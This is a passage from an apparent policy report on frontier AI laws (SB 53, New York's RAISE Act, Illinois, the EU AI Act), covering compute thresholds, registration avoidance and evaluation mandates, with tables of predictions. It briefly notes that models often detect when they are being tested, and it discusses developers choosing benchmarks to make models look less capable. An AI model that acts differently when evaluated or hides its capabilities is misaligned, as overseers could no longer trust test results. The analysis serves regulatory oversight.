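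Critics disagree about whether thresholds cover too little or too much. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, argues that a compute threshold encourages companies to keep their models under it without making them less dangerous. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill in 2024, he questioned whether regulation should be based on compute or on actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26. According to the text of SB 53 in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025*, models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks in future.

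David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has the opposite concern. In October 2026, he argued that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports. If that figure is right for some developers and Kaplan's is right for Anthropic, models of similar ability can differ about tenfold in compute. That supports Sacks's view that a low threshold will cover some models well behind the frontier, but it also means a high threshold will miss some at the frontier.

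Lowering the line would help only for a while. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold reduction offsets about two years of drift.

Legislators have considered several other tests:

- **Spending.** A Michigan bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A company can't avoid this by moving compute between stages of training, but cheaper training would still take some developers out of the law.
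- **Performance.** An early draft of the bill that Newsom vetoed also covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a test would keep up with efficiency, but developers could not be sure of the result before training.
- **All developers.** In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. A compute line would then decide less, but many more companies would have duties.

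Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run. They expect a threshold of a tenth of that run's compute to capture 14 to 16 new models a year, which would give regulators a steadier workload than a fixed threshold would. But the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, so it would exempt models just as dangerous as those it had covered before.

The EU's combination of a compute threshold and a power to designate models below it seems the best of these designs for a first filter. The threshold gives most developers early notice, and the designation power reduces the reward for stopping just short of it. But developers have no duty to notify the Commission of models they consider below the threshold, so the power will do little unless the Commission has another way to find them.

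### Predictions

Under current law, developers will probably rarely game the 10^26 threshold, because those with the heaviest duties have usually crossed it already and the others have little to lose by crossing it. The main evidence against this prediction comes from chip controls, where Nvidia designed chips to fall just within each limit. But Nvidia needed a licence to sell chips in China that exceeded those limits, while the state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. A law that required approval before release would be much more like the chip controls.

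The confidence levels in Table 21 are judgments based on evidence from other fields and the short record in AI. "Clear bunching" means that independently checked figures cover at least 40 models within about a factor of three of the threshold on either side, and at least 20% of those models fall between 80% and 100% of the threshold.

**Table 21. Predictions for compute thresholds**

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
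|---|---|---|
| There will be no clear bunching below 10^26 FLOP before 2029 if the states' current duties stay in place | 75% | Clear bunching among models released in 2027 and 2028 |
| If clear bunching appears at either current line, it will appear first at the EU's 10^25, mostly among smaller providers | 60% | Clear bunching at 10^26 while comparable data show none at 10^25, or bunching at 10^25 mostly among the largest developers |
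| If a law requires government approval to release models above a fixed compute line, clear bunching will follow within two years | 75% | Data sufficient for the test show no clear bunching two years after the law takes effect |
| The first public dispute between a regulator and a developer over a compute total will concern what to count | 70% | The first such case alleges a hidden training run or falsified records |
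| By the end of 2028, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP will outperform every model that was public in early December 2026 on a broad set of independent tests | 80% | Tests and compute records for the leading models show none that qualifies by then |
| Fewer than 81 released models will have exceeded 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 60% | A count based on developers' own compute records reaches 81 by then |

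## What the evidence predicts for model registration

A company that decides it is below a compute threshold files nothing, so a register doesn't show which companies made that decision or whether they were right. The regulator can ask for the records behind a false entry, but it needs another source of information to tell whether a company with no entry is breaking the law or exempt.

Suppose 20 unregistered companies might have trained a frontier model, but only three were required to register. An office that investigated one at random would have a 15% chance of finding a violation. Now suppose cloud computing records let the office flag 90% of the companies that should have registered and 10% of the exempt ones. On average it would flag 2.7 of the three violators and 1.7 of the other 17, so about 61% of the flagged companies would be in violation.

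### Sources that could reveal a missing developer

**Table 22. Ways to check a register of AI developers**

| Source | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Companies with enough hardware to train a frontier model | Models trained on rented or smuggled chips |
| Cloud records | Customers that rent large amounts of computing for months | Developers with their own data centres; training split between cloud companies or done abroad |
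| Public releases | Models that anyone can buy or download | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Whistleblowers | Internal models, compute totals and plans to avoid registering | Developers whose staff fear retaliation or don't know the rules |
| Other registers and legal filings | Developers that have accepted a similar duty elsewhere | Developers that have filed nowhere |

Chip sales and cloud records are better evidence of computing capacity than of how it is used. A cluster of 100,000 chips like those in the earlier example could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month, but its owner might be using it to run finished models for customers. New York's act also does not require chip sellers or cloud companies to report large customers.

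Public releases show that a model exists but often not how much compute went into it. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI identified at least 201 models above the compute level at which the European Commission generally considers a model general-purpose, and another 126 that might be above it. That level is far below the systemic-risk threshold. More than a third of the candidates therefore couldn't be confidently classified by outsiders.

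Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps, but New York has weakened their position. As National Law Review explained, the original RAISE Act banned retaliation against employees who disclosed serious dangers. The final text from the New York State Senate has no such section, though other laws may still protect these employees. Members of the public can report safety incidents to the new office, which may review the reports but doesn't have to.

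Competitors have a financial reason to help enforce registration. Large developers share the office's running costs, so each one that stays off the register raises the others' bills. If ten developers should split a $10 million budget equally and one doesn't register, the other nine each pay about $111,000 more.

Comparing registers should work better for AI than it did for data brokers, because the states that register brokers define them differently. In a letter about California's register, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025) pointed out that Texas sets a minimum size, while Oregon and Vermont do not. California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a large frontier developer. A company that accepts that it is a large developer under California's SB 53, and also serves customers in New York, should therefore appear on New York's list. The EU's list is a weaker check, since a model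 can be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below the states' threshold of 10^26.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments require developers to register each model before releasing it, and require businesses to verify that any frontier model they use is on the register. A developer that didn't register would then lose sales even if the regulator never found it. This resembles the paper trail that made it harder for Chilean firms to hide their sales to other businesses. The check would not cover models that a developer uses only internally, and New York's list couldn't support it because the list names developers, not models.

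### A taxonomy of avoision

A company may be able to stay off a register without breaking the law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues ways companies might practise avoision under the EU AI Act, limited to those that would benefit the company financially. It sorts them into three tiers, depending on whether the company tries to escape the act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or fall into a category with lighter duties.

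**Table 23. Three tiers of avoision, with one strategy from each**

| Tier | Possible strategy under the AI Act | Precedent from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Run an AI system outside the EU and have people there use its output to make decisions that affect Europeans | When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals instead |
| Exemptions | Present commercial development as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
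| Categories | Choose benchmarks on which a model looks less capable, so that it does not count as posing systemic risk | Chrysler designed a car to qualify as a light truck, which faced looser environmental rules |

Yew and colleagues argue mostly from precedent. They acknowledge that little avoision of the act had been documented, because it was new and companies were still deciding how to respond. They therefore inferred many of the strategies from other fields, and they warn that courts may yet rule some of them out. Their taxonomy gives regulators a useful list of weak points to check, but it can't show how often companies will exploit them.

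Many of the strategies also concern AI products for specific uses, such as education, rather than the general-purpose models that frontier laws cover. Some would do little to help a frontier developer avoid registration.

### Which strategies would work against a register

**Internal models.** The EU Act covers models connected to the EU market and exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research and development. As Yew and colleagues note, the exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A company could therefore call an unreleased model research and notify the Commission only when it prepares to sell it.

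New York leaves less room for this, because a large developer must file if it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, even if it never releases one. A bank that trained such a model for its own staff would have to register, but no public release would reveal that the model existed. The office should learn something about registered developers' internal models from the confidential risk summaries those developers normally send every three months.

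A foreign developer with no operations in New York can avoid the state's duties by not offering its models there. This is exit, as when American newspapers blocked European readers. Free downloads are harder to classify because the act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which could include a download by someone in New York. Even if the act covers a foreign developer, the state may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American staff or assets.

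**Open-source and academic models.** A developer that publishes the parameters of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk must still notify the European Commission, because the EU's open-source exemption excludes such models. New York has no open-source exemption. It exempts a state research consortium and academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, but not research by companies.

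The largest gap probably concerns companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It could therefore add almost 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and have no duty to notify. If it instead trained its own model with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk.

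It can be hard to tell that a model is a modified version of another. In March 2026, the software company Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 without disclosing that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This emerged only after Kimi employees examined the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). A Cursor executive then said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the final model's compute, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports.

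If that figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as was used to train the base model, which is nine times the Commission's one-third threshold. If the base model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, the finished model would have taken 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold if the base model's compute and Cursor's both count. Neither report suggests that Cursor broke a registration rule, but a regulator who knew only that Composer 2 existed could not have worked out which companies' compute to add up.

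New York's definition is less clear about modified models. It counts changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but does not specify whether a company must count a training run that someone else paid for. If so, a large company could become a frontier developer by lightly adjusting a model already above 10^26 FLOP. If not, it could build on such a model and stay off the list.

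Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that under the Commission's guidelines, later versions that the original provider develops from the same large training run never count as new models. A register could therefore contain one entry for several increasingly capable versions, even if the provider obeyed every rule. McKernon and colleagues' proposal would reduce this problem by requiring developers to confirm or update their entries twice a year.

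**Separate legal entities.** A company might avoid registration in New York by funding an independent laboratory that it does not control. A subsidiary would not work, because New York counts affiliates' revenue. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a new independent laboratory could train a very large model and stay off the list until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

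In the EU, companies may dispute which of them is the provider. Yew and colleagues call this "finger-pointing" and cite a precedent from data protection, in which Microsoft argued that schools, not Microsoft, had to inform students about the use of their data.

### Who will register

The largest developers have little to gain by not registering in New York. They are already well known, and most have published safety frameworks. The filing requires little beyond basic company details, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A data broker that registers in California exposes itself to mass deletion requests, but a large AI developer's other duties apply whether or not it files.

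The fines alone might not persuade developers to register. A developer that stayed off the list for a year might owe about $1.4 million, which is less than 0.3% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. But a well-known developer would almost certainly get caught, and staying off the list would save it little more than its share of the office's costs.

Gaps in the register are most likely among three groups of companies whose status is doubtful. A company that modifies an existing model would in effect concede by filing that it is a large frontier developer, which would make it harder to dispute the act's other duties. If it can plausibly argue that it is exempt, it may prefer to wait until the office asks. A foreign developer may expect no penalty, and a company with only internal models may expect nobody to notice that it has not filed.

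The large gaps in the four states' data broker registers are a poor guide to how large the gaps in a model register will be. Those registers covered hundreds of brokers, many of them obscure, whereas there are probably only a dozen or so large frontier developers, and regulators, journalists and competitors watch most of them. S&P Global missed California's data broker deadline, apparently because of an administrative error, so a late filing by a large AI developer would be weak evidence of evasion.

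The trials in Peru and Brazil suggest that contacting firms directly leads some to register. New York could easily write to every company that might qualify, but it may not have the staff to look much further, since the attorney general's AI unit was still hiring in November, according to EconoTimes. The new office will also have trouble reaching developers it doesn't know about, just as inspectors couldn't find some of the firms on their lists.

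### What New York's list could show in 2027

Large developers must file by 1 January 2027. Once the office publishes its list, researchers can compare it with the frameworks that developers publish for California and with Illinois's list. They should also save dated copies of the office's list. A company that first appears in May might have filed late, responded to a letter from the office, or just trained its first frontier model, and the date would help researchers work out which.

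Even a complete list would show only that developers had filed, not how risky their models are or whether their safety reports are accurate. The office could ask developers to add each model's training compute and the name of any base model, which would help it find borderline cases, especially among modifiers. The office's first annual report is not due until 2028, and its information on incidents will be anonymous and aggregated, so the report may not help identify missing developers.

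The predictions in Table 24 assume that New York's act remains in force and that the office publishes its list by mid-2027. The confidence levels are again judgments.

**Table 24. Predictions for registration**

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, or their affiliates, will all be on New York's list by the end of June 2027 | 90% | Any of the three is missing on that date |
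| The list will contain fewer than 15 corporate groups at the end of 2027 | 75% | It contains 15 or more |
| No evidence will emerge by the end of 2028 that a developer with a published SB 53 framework deliberately stayed off the list in 2027 | 90% | A court ruling, a regulator's finding or the company's own documents show that one did |
| The first company that New York publicly accuses of failing to register will be a modifier, a foreign developer or a company that has released no frontier model | 65% | The first case concerns an American company that trained and released its own frontier model |

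## What the evidence predicts for evaluation mandates

Evaluation mandates require tests to find out what frontier models can do, which a register of developers can't show. How informative these tests are depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator, whether the developer knows when testing takes place, which version of the model the evaluator gets, and what the developer has to publish.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

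California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this a "self-described policy commitment", unlike the audit that Illinois requires. In the EU, providers normally run or arrange the tests, but Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

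The closest evidence comes from Gujarat, where false passes fell by about 80% once plants stopped choosing and paying their own auditors and other teams repeated some of the readings. Under the Illinois bill, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The version that the Illinois Senate passed forbids a "financial interest" between developer and auditor but does not define the term, so the ban may not cover other contracts between them. Such contracts appear to have compromised the firms that monitored air quality in Chinese cities.

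An AI regulator would have to adapt the Gujarat reform. A pollution reading has a correct value that a second team can check by measuring again, but the result of a dangerous-capability test depends on how hard the evaluator tries, for example on how many prompts they write and which tools they give the model. Finding a dangerous ability shows that it exists, but an evaluator who finds none may have stopped too early, so careless testing makes models look safer than they are. A regulator could pay a second team to repeat some of the tests and reward it for finding abilities that the first team missed.

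There are also few qualified evaluators, so a lottery might assign a developer one without the necessary skills or security. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to review its risk reports more broadly. Williams and Freund reply in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend legal protection for outside evaluators in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose advice shaped SB 53. This protection could let more evaluators test released models without the developer's approval.

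Anthropic has taken a small step towards making the choice of reviewer independent of its management. According to the company's log of policy changes, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers since April 2026.

### When the tests take place and on which version

Air pollution rose on days when American monitors were not sampling, and Volkswagen's software detected the official emissions test and cut emissions during it. An AI developer has even more control over its evaluation, because evaluators usually need its permission to test an unreleased model. It could give them a version with stronger safeguards than customers will get. Once the model is on sale, evaluators could buy access anonymously, like the mystery shoppers in Chile's fish markets, and compare the two versions.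 They cannot do this for a model that the developer uses only internally. Recent models also often detect that they are being tested, which can make the results unrepresentative even if the developer does not intend it.

A developer's choice of which version to test can greatly affect a model's ranking. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the score of an experimental version that ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd there. European carmakers had similar freedom in preparing cars for the old carbon dioxide test.

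Road tests exposed the problem with cars, which change little after they leave the factory, but a developer can change an AI model's parameters, instructions or safeguards at any time. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework describes how the developer decides when a model has changed that much, according to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. An auditor could at least compare digital fingerprints of the tested model and the one customers use.

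### Selective reporting

A developer can mislead the public without falsifying anything if it runs many tests and publishes only the best results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. The site let developers choose which scores to publish. Its operators disputed parts of the analysis, but publishing only the best of many scores exaggerates performance. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores have a random error of about 10 points (one standard deviation), the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

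A leaderboard rewards high scores, while a test for dangerous abilities rewards low ones. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of scoring below a danger limit on any one run. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score will pass with a probability of

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

SB 53 partly guards against selective reporting. A developer must summarise the risk assessments it carries out under its framework and their results, and may not make materially misleading statements. But it need not list every run or any tests outside the framework, and it can redact trade secrets and security details. Like New York City employers with unfavourable bias audits, it may have an incentive to leave some results out. A mandate could reduce selective reporting by requiring developers to register their tests in advance and report every run.

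### Promises that developers write themselves

SB 53 fines a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but ARI points out that the law sets no standard for how strong the framework must be. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. The law also does not require a company to mitigate a catastrophic risk it has found in a deployed model.

Suppose a developer can promise either to complete a specific set of tests before every release or to test "as appropriate". The developer would have a 20% chance of breaking the specific promise in a given year and a 2% chance of breaking the vague one. Customers would trust the specific promise more, and that extra trust would be worth $100,000 a year to the developer.

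- If the expected penalty for a breach is $100,000, the specific promise costs $20,000 a year in penalties and the vague one $2,000. The extra trust is worth more than the $18,000 difference, so the developer makes the specific promise.
- If stricter enforcement raises the expected penalty to $1 million, the difference grows to $180,000, and the developer switches to the vague promise.

The probability of compliance then rises from 80% to 98%, even if the developer runs fewer tests. In most economic models of enforcement, the government sets the standard and the firm decides whether to meet it. Here the developer also chooses the standard, so stricter enforcement can lead it to choose a weaker one.

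SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover ten topics, and the developer must publicly justify material changes. But a developer can address all ten topics in language that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation of a framework under the law remains legally unclear. The EU leaves less room for vague promises, because companies that sign its code of practice must submit frameworks that meet specified criteria.

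Governments could also write more of the rules themselves. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting with mostly high-level principles, provided that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them. SB 53 gives developers this flexibility without much of the oversight. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law, so the state could still ask for more detail.

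### How the frameworks have changed

Developers wrote vague frameworks before any state could enforce them. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger promises were feasible.

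**Table 25. Some changes to company frameworks**

| Date | Change | Direction | Status of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic extends the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after completing one round three days late | Weaker | Not yet introduced |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more kinds of malicious insiders from a security standard | Weaker | Before the legislature |
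| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause and adds regular risk reports | Weaker on action, stronger on disclosure | In force |
| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its trust approve outside reviewers | Stronger | In force |
| June 2026 | xAI replaces a numerical limit on dishonesty with a qualitative criterion | Vaguer | In force |

The February 2026 change attracted the most attention. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause development or deployment if it could not keep risks acceptably low, although a footnote let it relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. The new version drops the pledge. It also turns some future security measures, such as protection against theft by state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three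 to six months. Williams and Freund at first viewed the update negatively but came to see it more favourably, partly because of these reports.

The rewrite came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the law probably did not cause it. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to ambiguous test results, slow government action and safeguards that one company could not achieve alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year, since well before the law passed (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The rewritten policy is also separate from Anthropic's SB 53 document, although the law defines "framework" so broadly that a court might decide the definition covers both.

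Karnofsky's account does support the underlying mechanism, with reputational damage in place of fines. He writes that staff may follow the letter rather than the spirit of a commitment they consider unreasonable. He would also have argued for a "far less ambitious" first policy if any later loosening had seemed dishonourable. When breaking or revising a promise would do more damage to a company's reputation, the company has more reason to promise less at the start.

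The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, and there is no evidence that the incentive distorted its judgment. But the case shows how much discretion a developer can have over a result that determines its own duties.

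Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. A law that prescribes which topics frameworks must cover and punishes broken promises could lead companies to write longer documents with weaker commitments. Competition between companies could weaken the commitments just as well.

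When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic said the law would ensure that developers could not quietly abandon their safety practices. In February, Anthropic announced and explained a change to its own safety commitments, as the law would have required if the change had been to the separate legal document. Public disclosure can therefore work as intended without preventing a developer from dropping a commitment.

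Researchers could test the law's effect more directly by asking raters who don't know the dates to compare versions from before and after SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the earlier versions used by five large Western developers. If legal liability weakens promises, it should weaken them more in documents that states can enforce than in voluntary policies. The effect should also be visible in 2027, as developers prepare for the Illinois audits.

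### Fines compared with the stakes

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than one day's sales for a company with annual revenue of $500 million. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith from the bill's ban on misleading claims, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

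**Table 26. Maximum fines expressed as time spent earning revenue**

| Maximum fine | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York or Illinois) | 18 hours | 53 minutes |
| $3 million (later violations in New York or Illinois) | 2.2 days | 2.6 hours |
| 3% of worldwide turnover (EU) | 11 days | 11 days |

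The EU's alternative ceiling of €15 million is close to 3% of turnover for the smaller company.

Whether a fine deters a developer also depends on the chance of getting caught and the other losses that would follow. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue could gain $20 million by skipping a month of tests and has a 10% chance of getting caught. The fine and other losses would have to exceed $200 million to deter it. The EU's maximum fine for this developer, $300 million, would be enough by itself. A single fine in California would be $1 million, so the other losses would have to exceed $199 million.

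Lawsuits could cost that much, but at $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law, a court would have to count about 80,000 violations. Damage to reputation is harder to estimate. If it made up 86% of the total penalty, as in the study of environmental prosecutions that Heyes cites, a $1 million fine would come with about $6 million in reputational losses, though AI companies could lose much more or much less. The EU can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 of the AI Act. A developer that earned a fifth of its $10 billion annual revenue in Europe would lose about $167 million in sales for each month that all its models were off the market there.

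Most of these losses would follow a visible accident or scandal. A developer that skips a test without harming anyone may face only the fine, and is less likely to be caught. The threat of lawsuits can also lead developers to prefer a lenient evaluator, because plaintiffs could use a bad test result as evidence.

Higher fines alone would therefore be a poor remedy for weak testing. They would deter some violations, but they would also give developers another reason to write vague frameworks. Minimum standards for the tests would leave much less room for vagueness, and repeat tests by evaluators the developer did not choose would make violations more likely to be detected.

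### What the Illinois audits could show

In Illinois, large developers must start hiring auditors in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Under the Senate's version of the bill, the audit report must describe any material deviations from the law, the developer's internal controls, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep the report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

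A clean audit will mean more for a developer whose framework makes specific promises than for one whose promises are vague, since the auditor checks compliance with the framework and does not have to test the model. Readers will therefore need to compare each report with the developer's framework. They could also check whether developers replace auditors who find problems, and whether later incidents reveal violations that an auditor missed. Employees could also contradict a favourable report, since Illinois protects whistleblowers and lets them use the attorney general's hotline (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). With perhaps a dozen developers to compare, only large differences will stand out.

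### Predictions

The predictions in Table 27 assume that the current laws stay in force unless they state otherwise. The confidence levels are judgments, as before.

**Table 27. Predictions for evaluation mandates**

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of the audit reports published under Illinois's act by the end of 2029 will find substantial compliance | 85% | More than a fifth of the reports find otherwise |
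| When evaluators whom the developer did not choose repeat its dangerous-capability tests, they will find greater capability more often than less | 75% | At least ten such comparisons by the end of 2030 show no difference or the opposite pattern |
| During 2027, more large developers will weaken specific promises in their legally binding frameworks than will strengthen them | 60% | Raters who do not know the dates find at least as many developers strengthening their promises |
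| The first fine under any of the three state laws will concern a missing document, a late report or a false statement, not the quality of an evaluation | 75% | The first fine punishes a developer for inadequate testing |
| If a law makes release depend on a numerical test score and lets developers choose the evaluator, reported scores will bunch just on the passing side within two years | 70% | At least 40 reported scores show no excess there two years after the law takes effect |
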